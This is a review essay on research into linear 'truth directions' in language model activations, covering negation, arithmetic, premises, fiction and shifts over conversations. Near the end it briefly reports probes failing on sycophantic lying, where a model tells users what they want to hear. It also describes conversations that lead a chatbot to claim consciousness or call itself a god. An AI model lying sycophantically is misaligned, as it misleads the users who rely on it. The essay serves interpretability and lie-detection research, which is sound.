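Researchers who look for truth in a model's activations have mostly looked for a truth direction, a single direction that separates true statements from false ones across many topics, rather than for a specific belief, such as one about Paris. A model that has a truth direction must register truth in some general way, whatever else it represents about each proposition. It is harder to establish what the direction responds to, and the best evidence comes from the statements it misclassifies.

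### A direction shared by cities, Spanish words and numbers

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, made a detailed early case for a truth direction. They studied three of Meta's Llama-2 models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and used statements so simple that the models could very probably classify them correctly as true or false. Each dataset had a fixed template, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]" or "x is larger than y", and one dataset gave the meanings of Spanish words. Further datasets negated statements with "not" or joined two of them with "and" or "or".

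To decide which activations to read, Marks and Tegmark gave the 13B model a prompt with two labelled examples, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They then ran the same prompt with "Toronto" instead of "Chicago", which makes the statement true, and copied single activations from this run into the first one. This technique, called patching, identified three groups of activations that push the model towards "TRUE". The activations at the city's name probably encoded the city, and those at the end of the prompt directly encoded the coming answer. The third group was at the last word of the statement and the full stop after it. The model has processed the whole statement by then, and these activations affect its answer, so Marks and Tegmark hypothesised that they hold the statement's truth value.

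Linear probes often worked on subjects they hadn't been trained on. In the two larger models tested, probes trained on number comparisons ("larger than" and "smaller than") were more than 95 per cent accurate on statements about what Spanish words mean in English. The two datasets have almost no words in common, so the probes can't have relied on vocabulary.

The probes could still have been detecting likely text, since true sentences about cities are usually more probable than false ones. Negation reverses this relationship. After "The city of Paris is not in", Llama-2-70B assigns "France" the highest probability of any country, although it makes the sentence false. The correlation between a statement's truth and the log probability the model assigned it was 0.85 for the statements about cities and −0.63 for their negations. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on nonfactual text that ended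 in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. These probes did well on the Spanish translations, where likelihood closely tracks truth, but did worse than chance on datasets where it doesn't.

Finally, they tested whether the model uses the direction. They subtracted the mean activation for false statements from the mean for true ones and added this difference to the activations for false Spanish translations. On their scale, 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model called false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. In Llama-2-13B, adding the direction computed from statements about cities and their negations scored 0.85, and subtracting it from true statements scored 0.97. A direction fitted to the same data by logistic regression, a standard way of training a linear probe, scored only 0.33 and 0.52, although it classified the translations about as well.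 Logistic regression tilts its direction to avoid interference from other features, as the probe (1, −1) does in the two-neuron example.

The intervention results are weaker evidence than they seem, because the direction derived from text that was merely likely scored 0.70 and 0.54 on the same test. Likelihood and truth are so closely correlated in the Spanish set that moving the activations along either direction may have much the same effect. Marks and Tegmark also could not distinguish "true" from "commonly believed", because all their statements were uncontroversial.

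### Why text would teach a model to register truth

Language models are trained to predict text, whether or not it is true, so it isn't obvious why they should develop a truth direction. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest that it develops because true statements tend to occur near each other, as do false ones. For example, a text that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to also claim that the Earth is flat, so a model that represents the first claim as false can better predict the second.

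To test this, they built a very small transformer, the type of network used in language models. Each training text has four tokens, x y x′ y′. Here x and x′ are subjects, such as "the capital of France" and "Churchill's nationality", and y and y′ are attributes, such as "Paris" and "British". Each subject x has one correct attribute, g(x). With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random.

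Suppose the model has memorised all the correct attributes and has just read x y x′. If it ignores the first pair, it can do no better than to give g(x′) a probability of about ρ. If it checks whether y = g(x), it knows almost for certain whether the next attribute will be correct or random. With a large number of possible attributes, this check reduces the average prediction loss on y′ by

H(ρ) = −ρ·log₂ρ − (1 − ρ)·log₂(1 − ρ) bits

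The saving is 1 bit if half the texts are true, and about 0.08 bits if 99 per cent of them are.

The simplest version of the network has one attention layer, which averages contributions from the tokens so far, and a normalisation step, which rescales the resulting vector to a fixed length. After training, the contributions of x and y add up to

−α₁·e(x) + β₁·u(g(x)) + α₂·e(g⁻¹(y)) − β₂·u(y)

Here e(x) is the vector for x as an input, u(y) is the vector for y as a prediction, and g⁻¹(y) is the subject that y belongs to. The four coefficients are positive, and the vectors for different tokens are perpendicular. If y is the correct attribute of x, then g(x) = y and g⁻¹(y) = x, so the terms cancel in pairs. With all four coefficients equal to 1, the sum has length 0 for a true pair and length 2 for a false one.

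Normalisation lets a linear probe detect this difference in length. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that without it, no linear probe on the network's output at y could separate true from false. Normalisation divides the whole vector by its length, so a component that is the same in every text, such as the one that marks the token's position, comes out larger after a true pair than after a false one. A linear probe can detect that difference. The same rescaling makes the model more confident about g(x′) after a true pair.

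When all the parameters were trained on texts that were 99 per cent true, the network memorised the facts within 1,000 batches. It then predicted the correct attribute even in false texts. Truth became linearly decodable only after about 7,500 batches, at about the time the network became less confident after false pairs. Small transformers trained on pairs of English sentences went through the same two phases. When every text was true, the synthetic network with all its parameters trained developed no truth direction, as would be expected if networks learn the direction from a mix of true and false texts. However, the simplest version, with fixed attention, developed one even when every text was true.

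It is less clear whether real text has the required pattern. In a collection of news articles, pairs of events marked as certainly false occurred in the same article about twice as often as expected by chance. But these labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so a strike accurately reported as *not* having taken place would also be marked certainly false. In a more direct test on Llama-3-8B, putting two false sentences before a factual one made the correct completion 4.55 times less probable than putting two true sentences there. Ravfogel and colleagues present their mechanism as one way a truth direction could arise, and probably not the only one.

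If real models work like this, a truth direction contains very little of any particular belief. The toy network stores each fact in the weights that link a subject to its attribute, and the truth direction represents only whether the text matches that fact. An experimenter can use the direction to test whether the network has stored the fact that Paris is the capital of France, but only by giving the network that sentence. The experiments with English sentences also used one relation at a time, such as where people work, so they don't explain why a model would use the same direction for statements about cities and statements about Spanish words.

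### Statements with "not"

Negation was the first serious obstacle to the idea of a general truth direction. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained small neural networks, not linear probes, to judge whether statements were true from the activations of a Llama model with 33 billion parameters. These networks correctly classified only 37 to 41 per cent of negated scientific statements, depending on the layer, after training only on affirmative statements about other subjects. Guessing would score about 50 per cent, so the networks must have relied on something that often gave the wrong answer.

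Levinstein and Herrmann then added the affirmative scientific facts to the training data, along with 550 labelled, negated statements about companies. Accuracy on negated facts rose only to 53–60 per cent. They concluded that the original probes had probably learned some feature that merely correlates with truth in affirmative sentences. The result after retraining is weaker evidence against the probes than it seems, because negated statements made up only about 3 per cent of the training data. A probe could do well on the rest with a feature that fails on negation.

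Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure with two directions. They approximate the activation for a statement as

a ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here μ is the mean activation for statements on that topic, calculated separately for affirmative and negated statements. The truth label τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and the polarity p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general truth direction t_G points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements. Along the polarity-sensitive direction t_P, true statements lie further out than false ones if they are affirmative, but negated statements have the opposite order.

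For affirmative statements, the difference between true and false is 2(t_G + t_P), and for negated ones it is 2(t_G − t_P). A probe that follows the affirmative difference will work on negated statements only if the two differences point in roughly the same direction. Their dot product, leaving out the constant factor, is

(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = ‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²

If t_P is longer than t_G, the probe tends to label true negated statements as false and false ones as true. If they are equally long, it performs at about chance on negated statements, and if t_G is longer, it transfers to them. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels t_P and leaves t_G.

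Bürger and colleagues fitted the two directions at layer 12 of Llama-3-8B. They used AUROC to measure how well each direction ranked true statements above false ones, where 1 is a perfect ranking, 0.5 is chance and 0 is a perfectly reversed ranking. The general direction, t_G, scored 0.98 on affirmative and negated statements together. The polarity-sensitive direction scored close to 1 on affirmative statements and close to 0 on negated ones. Gemma and Mistral models had a similar pair of directions. A classifier that used t_G, with a small adjustment for polarity, was 94 per cent accurate on new topics and worked well on German translations.

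The product τ·p in the formula is the truth value of the statement with any "not" removed. For "Paris is not in France", τ and p are both −1, so the product is +1, as it is for "Paris is in France". The direction t_P could therefore represent whether the city and the country belong together, which resembles the match signal in the toy network. Marks and Tegmark had suggested "close association" as a feature that would behave this way.

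On that reading, a model would first check whether the parts of a sentence match and then take the "not" into account, so the balance between the two directions should change from layer to layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found such a change in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. They measured how much of the truth-related variance each direction explained, meaning the variation that remains after averaging out differences unrelated to truth:

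| Layer | Polarity-sensitive direction t_P | General direction t_G |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 0.38 | about 0.1 |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 |
| 16 | smaller than t_G, and falling | larger than t_P |

If t_G and t_P are perpendicular and the shares are proportional to their squared lengths, the affirmative and negated differences at layer 7 should have a cosine of (0.1 − 0.38)/(0.1 + 0.38), or about −0.58. A probe trained on affirmative statements should therefore rank false negated statements above true ones. The probe trained on statements about cities did this in layers 4 to 10, with an AUROC close to 0, but it transferred well in the middle layers. Marks and Tegmark had seen the same sequence in Llama-2-13B, where the differences for cities and negated cities pointed in opposite directions in early layers, then became perpendicular, and finally aligned.

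Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional structure at layer 12 is a stage in the model's processing rather than a universal property of how models represent truth. However, depth can't explain every failure, because Levinstein and Herrmann read three of the last nine layers of a 60-layer model, where the general direction should have taken over if that model's layers followed the same progression.

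Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, infer that only more capable models represent truth consistently under negation, and that when probes fail, the inconsistency is in the model. They trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negations of the same statements, in eight Llama models and on six topics. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B. They succeeded on four with Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five with Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six with the instruction-trained version of the 70B model. From the larger Llama-2 chat model onwards, the type of probe made little difference.

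This inference is weaker because the test counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success and used only one layer of each model. For Llama-3.1-8B that was layer 12, where the two directions are about equally strong and transfer is close to chance. The same probes might have succeeded on all six topics a few layers later. Stronger models may simply separate truth from polarity earlier, relative to their depth, than weaker ones.

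As a control, Bao and colleagues also replaced the trained weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random ones and trained probes on statements about animals. The AUROC fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58, so the probes could not have separated true statements from false ones using the words alone.

### What the shared directions leave out

Bürger and colleagues report that two components account for more than 60 per cent of the truth-related variance in affirmative and negated statements. They calculated this figure after averaging all the true statements in each dataset, and all the false ones, which left two vectors per dataset. As in the worked example with 100 propositions, such averaging removes almost anything specific to one proposition, so the figure isn't a share of everything the model represents about each statement. In the original activations, the same two components explained only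 about 10 per cent of the variance.

To find what the two directions missed, they also removed both from the activations and trained a new probe on the statements about cities. The probe still separated true from false statements about cities but failed on other topics. They infer that each topic has its own features that correlate with truth, which is why they balanced the topics when fitting t_G.

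Such a feature is more specific than a general truth signal but much less specific than a belief about Paris, because one direction covers hundreds of cities. It could also reflect how the dataset was put together. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that models encode truth along a spectrum, from general directions to domain-specific ones. They found that probes generalise poorly between empirical, logical and fictional truth. Bürger and colleagues say only that truth takes up at least two dimensions, and that other kinds of statement might reveal more structure, linear or not.

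Probes sometimes work on kinds of statement they weren't trained on. Bao and colleagues trained probes on single statements, using Llama-3.1-8B, and tested them on pairs joined by "and" or "or". The probes scored above chance on all six topics, though they did noticeably worse with "or" on three of them. Probes trained on single statements also had some success with trivia questions. About 55 per cent of the model's answers were correct overall. A probe accepted 80 per cent of the answers, and 64 per cent of those were correct.

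### Counting and arithmetic

A model could fail to mark a statement as true because it can't work out whether it is. Poulis and colleagues tested this with three groups of statements that need more and more steps to check. The first group contains single facts about cities, negated facts, and pairs of facts joined by "and". The second requires counting within lists of two, five or six cities, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille". The third contains equations with one, two or three operations, such as 37 + 15 = 52. For each type of statement, they trained a linear probe on the final token at every layer.

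The truth of the factual statements and the two-city lists became decodable in early to middle layers. Two-city lists don't really require counting, because a model can check whether both cities are in the country. The truth of arithmetic statements and longer lists became decodable in much later layers, and less clearly. Accuracy dropped when lists went from two cities to three, and lists of four or five were only slightly harder.

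Transfer failed at the same point. A probe trained on two-city lists scored only 0.57 on five-city lists, although a probe trained on five-city lists scored 0.82. Probes trained on equations with one operation did much worse on two and worse still on three. Training on the harder two-operation equations didn't help, as those probes still scored below 0.65 on three.

Yet a probe trained at layer 25 on one-operation equations had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the three types of factual statement. This is some of the best evidence that different subjects share a truth direction, because an equation and a sentence about Paris have almost nothing in common on the surface. Transfer failed between the two lists of cities, which look nearly the same, so resemblance between the training and test statements can't be all that determines whether a probe transfers. The number of steps seems to matter more,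 but statements that need more steps are also longer here, and Poulis and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out an effect of length.

In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) varied the form of statements rather than their difficulty, corrupting them and testing whether probes could still separate true from false. They conclude that representations of truthfulness rely on superficial resemblance to familiar text. This is compatible with probes transferring from equations to facts, since both can take familiar forms without looking alike. It also means that a probe's failure on an oddly worded sentence is poor evidence that the model lacks the belief.

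### Asking the model to judge

An instruction to judge a statement, unlike a premise or an earlier remark in a conversation, adds no information about whether the statement is true, but it might still change how the model represents the answer. Poulis and colleagues compared probes trained on bare statements with probes trained on the same statements placed between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". For the three types of factual statement, the directions of the two kinds of probe were almost perpendicular, but probes trained with differently worded instructions pointed in much the same direction.

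In an experiment reported in the paper's appendix, Poulis and colleagues kept the question but removed "Answer:". The direction was again close to the one for bare statements, so the question alone didn't cause the rotation. Adding "Answer:" moves the probe from the full stop that ends the statement to the position where the model is about to reply. The patching experiment on Llama-2 found two separate groups of activations at these positions, one that seemed to hold the statement's truth value and one that encoded the coming answer.

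The probes with the cue may therefore detect an answer signal, such as how likely the model is to write "Yes". That would also help to explain why the instructions improved transfer. Probes trained on two-operation equations transferred only weakly to factual statements presented without instructions, but had an average AUROC of 0.96 when the prompt included any of the instructions. If the model represents "Yes" the same way whatever the subject, a probe for it will generalise very well. The direction that transfers best could therefore be the least informative about how the model represents the proposition.

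This explanation is uncertain because Poulis and colleagues did not analyse what the models answered. One of their instructions asked only whether the model was *able* to evaluate the statement, which, taken literally, could be answered "Yes" every time. The direction found with this instruction still lined up with the others. Putting a meaningless sentence before the statement and "Answer:" after it also changed the direction, but less than the real instructions did and without the same improvement in transfer.

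### What a low cosine can and cannot show

Several studies treat perpendicular probes as evidence that a model has separate truth signals. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) studied whether a model's own answers were correct, as Armstrong and colleagues did, rather than whether a statement in the prompt was true. Both studies found that the directions for different tasks had little in common.

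Nearly perpendicular probes can still share a signal. Suppose that v is a general truth direction, and that n₁ and n₂ are features specific to two tasks, with all three vectors perpendicular and of length 1. Let the two probes be

w₁ = 0.3v + 0.95n₁ and w₂ = 0.3v + 0.95n₂

The cosine similarity between the two probes is only about 0.09. If the statements in the second task don't differ along n₁, the first probe ranks them by v alone and transfers perfectly. If they differ a lot along n₁ for reasons unrelated to truth, the probe fails. The cosine is the same in both cases, so only a transfer test can distinguish the two cases.

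The example also suggests why training on more tasks should help. The tasks share v but each has its own n, so a probe fitted to many tasks is more likely to rely on v. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that probes trained on a single task did not generalise across tasks, and that training on more than 40 datasets improved generalisation. If the tasks shared no signal, adding more of them should have made little difference on new ones.

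### Telling the explanations apart

When a truth probe fails on a new kind of statement, at least four explanations are possible. The model may have several linear truth signals, and the probe may have found the wrong one. The probe may rely on a surface feature whose relationship to truth is different in the new statements. The model may never have computed whether the statement is true. Or it may have computed this but represented the result in a code that a linear probe at the final token can't decode.

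These explanations predict different patterns if an experimenter also trains a new probe on the statements that caused the failure and asks the model to judge them itself:

| Explanation | AUROC of the old probe | AUROC of a new linear probe | Model's own judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several linear signals | Near 0.5 | High | Mostly right |
| Surface feature that reverses | Near 0 | High | Right or wrong |
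| Truth never computed | Near 0.5 | Near 0.5, unless some clue gives the label away | Near chance |
| Code the probe can't read | Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 | Mostly right |

The surface-feature explanation best fits the results for negated statements in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A probe that had missed the relevant information would score about 0.5, while a score near 0 means that the probe's output is systematically related to truth but with the wrong sign. A nonlinear code is unlikely to be the cause of the trouble with negation, because the probes in Levinstein and Herrmann's experiment were nonlinear and still failed. Bao and colleagues also found no clear advantage for nonlinear probes in the more capable models.

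The result for the five-city lists is harder to interpret. The new probe's score of 0.82 shows that the final token contains some linear information about the right answer. But the probe may have found a separate direction for counting, or only a cue that often accompanies the correct number. Poulis and colleagues warn that their probes may pick up task-specific features. If the model judged nearly all the lists correctly, it would have to contain more information about their truth than the probe recovered. If it made mistakes on the same lists as the probe, the probe might be reading the model's imperfect count.

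Probes trained on equations with three operations also did badly on such equations, with an AUROC of 0.59 when the prompt asked whether the equation was correct. The model may not have finished the calculation by the final token. Or it may store the result in a nonlinear form, or spread it over the equation's tokens without collecting it at the end. Poulis and colleagues say that they can't rule out nonlinear or distributed encodings, since they used only linear probes and read only the last token. Comparing the probes' verdicts with the model's own on each equation would show whether the model knew answers that the probes missed, but they left the models' behaviour to future work.

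## How context, fiction and speakers change what the signal reports

Researchers apply most truth probes to isolated statements such as "Paris is in France", which are clearly about the real world. But whether "Sherlock Holmes survived his fight with Moriarty" is true depends on what it is judged against. It is not true of the real world, because neither man existed. It is true within Arthur Conan Doyle's stories, because Holmes later turns out to have escaped. A prompt that contains only "The Final Problem", the story in which he seems to die, supports the opposite. Doctor Watson, who narrates most of the stories, believes for three years that Holmes is dead.

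A truth direction could track whether a statement is true in the world, true in a story, consistent with the text so far, or believed by a character. A bare statement about a city has the same truth value under all four standards, so a probe trained on such statements could be tracking any of them. Several research groups have therefore put other text before a statement and checked whether the probe's output changes.

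### Premises and hypotheses

Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, gave four models with 7 or 13 billion parameters one or more premises followed by a hypothesis. In one dataset, both sentences describe a picture that the model cannot see. The premise might be "Four children are playing in some water" and the hypothesis "The children are wet". In the other, the hypothesis is an answer to a school science question and the premises are relevant facts, such as that New York is in the northern hemisphere. The prompt labels each sentence "correct" or "incorrect", and the probe reads the activations at the hypothesis's label. The probe's outputs for the two possible labels are combined into one probability for the hypothesis, as in contrast-consistent search.

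Schouten and colleagues trained some probes on hypotheses alone and others on hypotheses that followed affirmed premises. They then tested all of them with premises that the prompt affirmed or negated. The most accurate logistic regression probes for Llama-2-7B gave these average probabilities:

| Test data | Training data | Supporting premise affirmed | Supporting premise negated | Contradicting premise negated | Contradicting premise affirmed |
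|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | Hypotheses alone | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| Science | With premises | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Pictures | Hypotheses alone | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Pictures | With premises | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.10 |

The probe's scores for hypotheses without a premise averaged about 0.50. Affirmed premises shifted the scores the correct way even when the probe's training data contained no premises. A direction fitted to isolated sentences therefore responds to preceding text. In Llama-2-7B, Schouten and colleagues found no layer where a probe both classified hypotheses better than chance and was unaffected by the premises.

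Negated premises are harder to interpret because a model could reasonably treat them in two ways. If it accepts the prompt's label, a supporting premise labelled incorrect should no longer support the hypothesis. It could also ignore the label and rely on its own estimate of whether the premise is true. The science results fall somewhere between these two patterns. However, the supported answers in the science data are also the correct ones, so a probe might favour them even without a premise.

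The picture results are clearer because the model has no information about the picture beyond the prompt. Negating the premise should remove its support for the hypothesis, but the probability stayed at 0.71, or 0.81 for the probe trained with premises. These probes seem to respond mainly to how well the hypothesis fits the content of the premise, whether the prompt affirms or denies that premise. The polarity-sensitive direction that Bürger and colleagues found responds to the word "not" in much the same way. Schouten and colleagues also point out that the wording of the hypothesis often reveals its label in this dataset, which seems to have influenced the logistic regression probes.

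Text that should have made no difference also changed the probes' verdicts. For the science probe trained on hypotheses alone, random letters in place of the premises changed the verdict 1.04 times as much as the real premises did, and unrelated premises changed it 0.90 times as much. Training with premises cut these ratios to 0.52 and 0.58. The ratios measure only the size of a change, so random letters may have raised the verdict on some hypotheses and lowered it on others. Even so, when a probe's verdict changes after a long prompt, some of the change may be unrelated to the prompt's content.

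Training also affects how a model treats earlier claims. Schouten and colleagues compared two versions of OLMo-7B, one of them trained to follow instructions. In the later layers of the instruction-trained version, the probe's outputs depended much more on whether the prompt affirmed or negated the premise. The researchers suggest that this training makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even when they conflict with its own evaluation.

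### Pushing a premise towards "false"

These results don't show whether the model uses the truth direction to get from premise to hypothesis, so Schouten and colleagues intervened on Llama-2-13B as it processed the science questions. In layers 8 to 14, they shifted the activations at the word "correct" after each affirmed premise, and at the full stop that followed, towards "false" along the probe's direction. The shift equalled the distance between the average correct statement and the average incorrect one. They then used the same direction to probe the hypothesis, where they had not intervened.

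Supported hypotheses became less probable and contradicted ones more probable, as expected if the model now treated the premises as doubtful. The largest change was a drop of about ten percentage points in the probability of supported hypotheses. Directions found by logistic regression had a smaller effect than those found by the difference in means or by a variant of contrast-consistent search.

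Attention can't simply have copied the push from the premise to the hypothesis, because contradicted hypotheses would then also have become less probable. The model must have combined the altered premise with information about how the two sentences are related. The effect is modest, though, at ten points, and Schouten and colleagues describe the direction as only one of the causes.

The experiment shows that the direction plays a role in inference, which partly meets the requirement that a model use its beliefs. But people also draw inferences from claims they don't accept. Someone who has read "The Final Problem" can work out that Watson will be grieving without believing that Holmes or Watson ever lived. A direction that marked claims as *holding in this text* would produce the same experimental result.

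### Changes over a conversation

Conversations are a harder test of this, because a chatbot may have asserted things in earlier turns that it would deny in a fresh prompt. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied mainly Gemma 3 27B, a chat model from Google. They wrote sets of yes-or-no questions in which the factual answer was "Yes" half the time and "No" half the time. They paired each question with both answers and recorded the model's activations at the "Yes" or "No" token. They then trained a regularised logistic regression, which penalises large weights to limit overfitting, to separate factual answers from non-factual ones on 90 per cent of a set of general questions.

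If φ(q, a) is the probe's score for answer a to question q, and a⁺ and a⁻ are the factual and non-factual answers, the result for a set of questions is

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

The margin is positive when the probe scores factual answers higher overall, and negative when it scores nonfactual answers higher.

As a control, Lampinen and colleagues first told the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should give the opposite of the real answer, and added two examples. The model's accuracy on general questions fell from 99 to 12 per cent, and the margin became negative. The probe had apparently learned which answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the factual one. So they trained a new probe that also had to identify the factual answers on opposite day, and used it for the main experiments.

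One prompt contained a published conversation in which a chatbot is drawn into talking about its own consciousness. In another, the chatbot describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. Gemma had produced neither conversation, but the prompts presented the chatbot's turns as Gemma's own. The margin stayed positive throughout for general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, but became negative for questions about the topic of the conversation.

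The model's own answers changed in the same way. After each conversation it still answered 95 per cent of the general questions correctly. Its accuracy on the consciousness questions fell from 86 to 36 per cent, and on the chakra questions from 78 per cent to zero. The consciousness result depends on counting "No" as the factual answer to questions such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences). The factual answers to the chakra questions are less disputable.

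Several further checks narrow down the cause:

- Gemma's representations changed in a similar way when it wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation, so the replayed script was not responsible.
- When the prompt was an argument between two copies of a language model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the margin swung back and forth with the speaker.
- Science fiction had much less effect. A story about a civilisation inside the sun hardly changed the margin, and one about a conscious language model changed it somewhat more.
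- Adding a turn in which the model criticised its earlier statements about chakras moved the margin back towards the factual answers, but not above zero.

The effect was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and almost absent in the 4-billion one, though the smallest model may be worse at using context. In the largest model, the effect appeared in nearly every layer where the probe could detect factuality. Contrast-consistent search did no better than the supervised probe, and after a conversation it often fell below chance even on general questions.

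Lampinen and colleagues prefer to explain the changes as role play rather than as changes in the model's knowledge or beliefs. They suggest that the conversation gives the model a role, such as a spiritual guide, and its representations adapt to that role. Their best evidence is the argument between two copies of the model, in which the representations switch sides at every turn. Everything said so far remains in the prompt, so a reader who was only weighing the accumulated evidence would have little reason to switch so often.

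The contrast with fiction fits too, since writing a story about a conscious machine doesn't require the model to speak as one. But the experiments used only a few conversations, and Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that asking the question may change the role. They also read the activations after the answer, so they could not test whether these representations cause the answer.

### Changing what counts as true

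Researchers can also include fiction in a probe's training data. A probe trained only on true and false statements has to classify "Smallville is located in Kansas" as one or the other. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, found that such probes often confidently classify statements as true or false when they are neither. They developed a linear probe that reads all of a statement's tokens and can be trained to separate true statements from everything else.

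*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) used this probe to measure what it calls representational stability. The researchers first trained the probe with false, fictional and made-up statements all labelled "not true". The fictional statements were about fictional places, medicines or words, while the made-up ones used invented names that the models were unlikely to have seen. The researchers then relabelled one group as true, retrained the probe on the same activations, and measured how far its direction turned and how many of its classifications changed.

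An earlier version of the paper, covering 16 models, reports these changes in the probe's verdicts:

| Subject | Invented names relabelled as true | Fiction relabelled as true |
|---|---|---|
| Locations of cities | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| Uses of medicines | 12.2% | 1.3% |
| Meanings of words | 40.6% | under 10% |

With invented names, the new direction for word meanings was often nearly perpendicular to the old one. The paper concludes that unfamiliar claims expose weaknesses in how models represent truth, while familiar fiction is represented stably and separately. The distances between sets of activations support the claim about fiction. For cities, true statements were 0.40 from false ones, 0.58 from those with invented names, and 2.28 from fictional ones.

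But those distances also suggest a less interesting explanation of the stability, which is that some groups of statements are easier to separate from the false ones than others. Suppose the true statements lie at (1, 0), the false ones at (−1, 0) and the fictional ones at (0, 5), and that the original probe is (1, 0). To count fiction as true, the probe only has to turn to (1, 0.2), which has a cosine of 0.98 with the original. If the invented names lie at (−1, 0.2), right beside the false statements, counting them as true while still rejecting the false ones takes a probe such as (1, 10), and the cosine falls to 0.10 even though the model is the same in both cases.

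The model's activations stay fixed throughout and only the labels change, so a change in the probe's verdict here isn't a change in what the model believes. The large figure for word meanings may not be robust. A revised version of the paper, with 21 models, reports that the probe almost always withdrew fewer than 10 per cent of its original "true" verdicts.

That version also tested the models' behaviour by listing the statements now labelled true in the prompt and asking the models to judge others. Models often stopped accepting more than half of the true statements they had accepted before, and invented names generally had more effect than fiction. This suggests that unfamiliar claims in the prompt make a model's answers less stable. But the probes weren't applied to activations from those prompts, so the test doesn't show whether the truth signal changed along with the answers.

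### What a character believes

Watson's mistake about Holmes is a false belief, and psychologists use stories about false beliefs to test theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think. In an early study that used such stories with language models, *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024), Zhu, Zhang and Wang paired each story with a claim that could be true for the main character, for an all-knowing observer, or for both. According to Schouten and colleagues, linear probes could decode whether the claim was true from each point of view, and steering along the probes' directions improved the model's performance on theory-of-mind tasks.

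A probe might succeed at this by picking up something simpler, such as whether the story mentions that the character left the room. Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, tested for this with control tasks, which typically train the same kind of probe on labels that the model is not expected to represent. If the probe does as well on these, its success on the real labels is weak evidence that the model represents them. They conclude that the representations of others' beliefs have real structure and are not just a product of accidental correlations. Larger models and fine-tuned ones represented these beliefs better.

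They also found that changes to the prompt disrupted the representations. If a probe stops detecting Watson's belief when the instructions change, it might have been detecting a feature of the prompt's format instead. Alternatively, the model may work out Watson's belief only when the prompt makes it relevant. Editing the activations could correct some of the models' wrong conclusions about characters, which is evidence that the models use at least part of the information the probes detect.

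If a model has separate linear signals for what Watson thinks and for what happened in the story, a direction that separates true from false doesn't by itself show whose point of view it represents. Even the signal for what happened covers only the facts of the story. Ying and colleagues report a related problem with real speakers. Their probes transferred well across most of the domains they tested but failed on sycophantic lying, in which a model tells users what they want to hear.

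### A changed belief or a changed context

The reversal in the chakras conversation has at least two possible explanations. The model may have come to believe what it was saying, or its belief may have stayed the same while the probe tracked what was taken as true in the conversation. The weights stay fixed during a conversation, and a fresh prompt would bring back the original answers, so the dispositional belief survives in at least that sense. The explanations differ on whether the occurrent belief changed and whether the original verdict is still present in the activations.

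A simple model shows why the probe can't settle this. For proposition i, let mᵢ be +1 if the model takes it to be true of the world and −1 if not. Let cᵢ be the same for what the current context supports, and rᵢ for what the model is expected to say. Suppose that the probe's score is

score = α·mᵢ + β·cᵢ + γ·rᵢ

For a bare statement, all three normally agree, so the score is (α + β + γ)·mᵢ. Training on such statements can make the sum α + β + γ large, but it can't determine how much each part contributes. Opposite day reverses rᵢ and leaves the other two unchanged, so including it in training pushes γ towards zero. This training doesn't separate α from β, because opposite day doesn't change the facts.

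The chakras conversation reverses the sign of cᵢ. If the model's belief hasn't changed, the score is (α − β)·mᵢ, which has the wrong sign whenever β is larger than α. If the belief has changed too, the score is −(α + β) times the original mᵢ, which also has the wrong sign. A negative margin is therefore consistent with both explanations.

Another possibility is that the model still represents its original verdict, but along a different direction. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, instructed four models to support or refute a statement, with and without a relevant passage. For each statement, they subtracted the activations just before the false response from those just before the true one, once with the passage and once without. The two resulting vectors were almost perpendicular in early layers and more alike in the middle layers, but never identical. Passages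 that contradicted what the model had learned turned the vector further than passages that agreed with it.

However, each of these vectors comes from a single statement, so it mixes truth with the choice between supporting and refuting, just as a single "Yes" minus "No" difference does. The angle between two such vectors doesn't show whether the direction for truth or the one for that choice has turned. A rotation could explain the results of Lampinen and colleagues only if it were limited to the topic under discussion, because the same probe still worked on general questions at the same point in the conversation.

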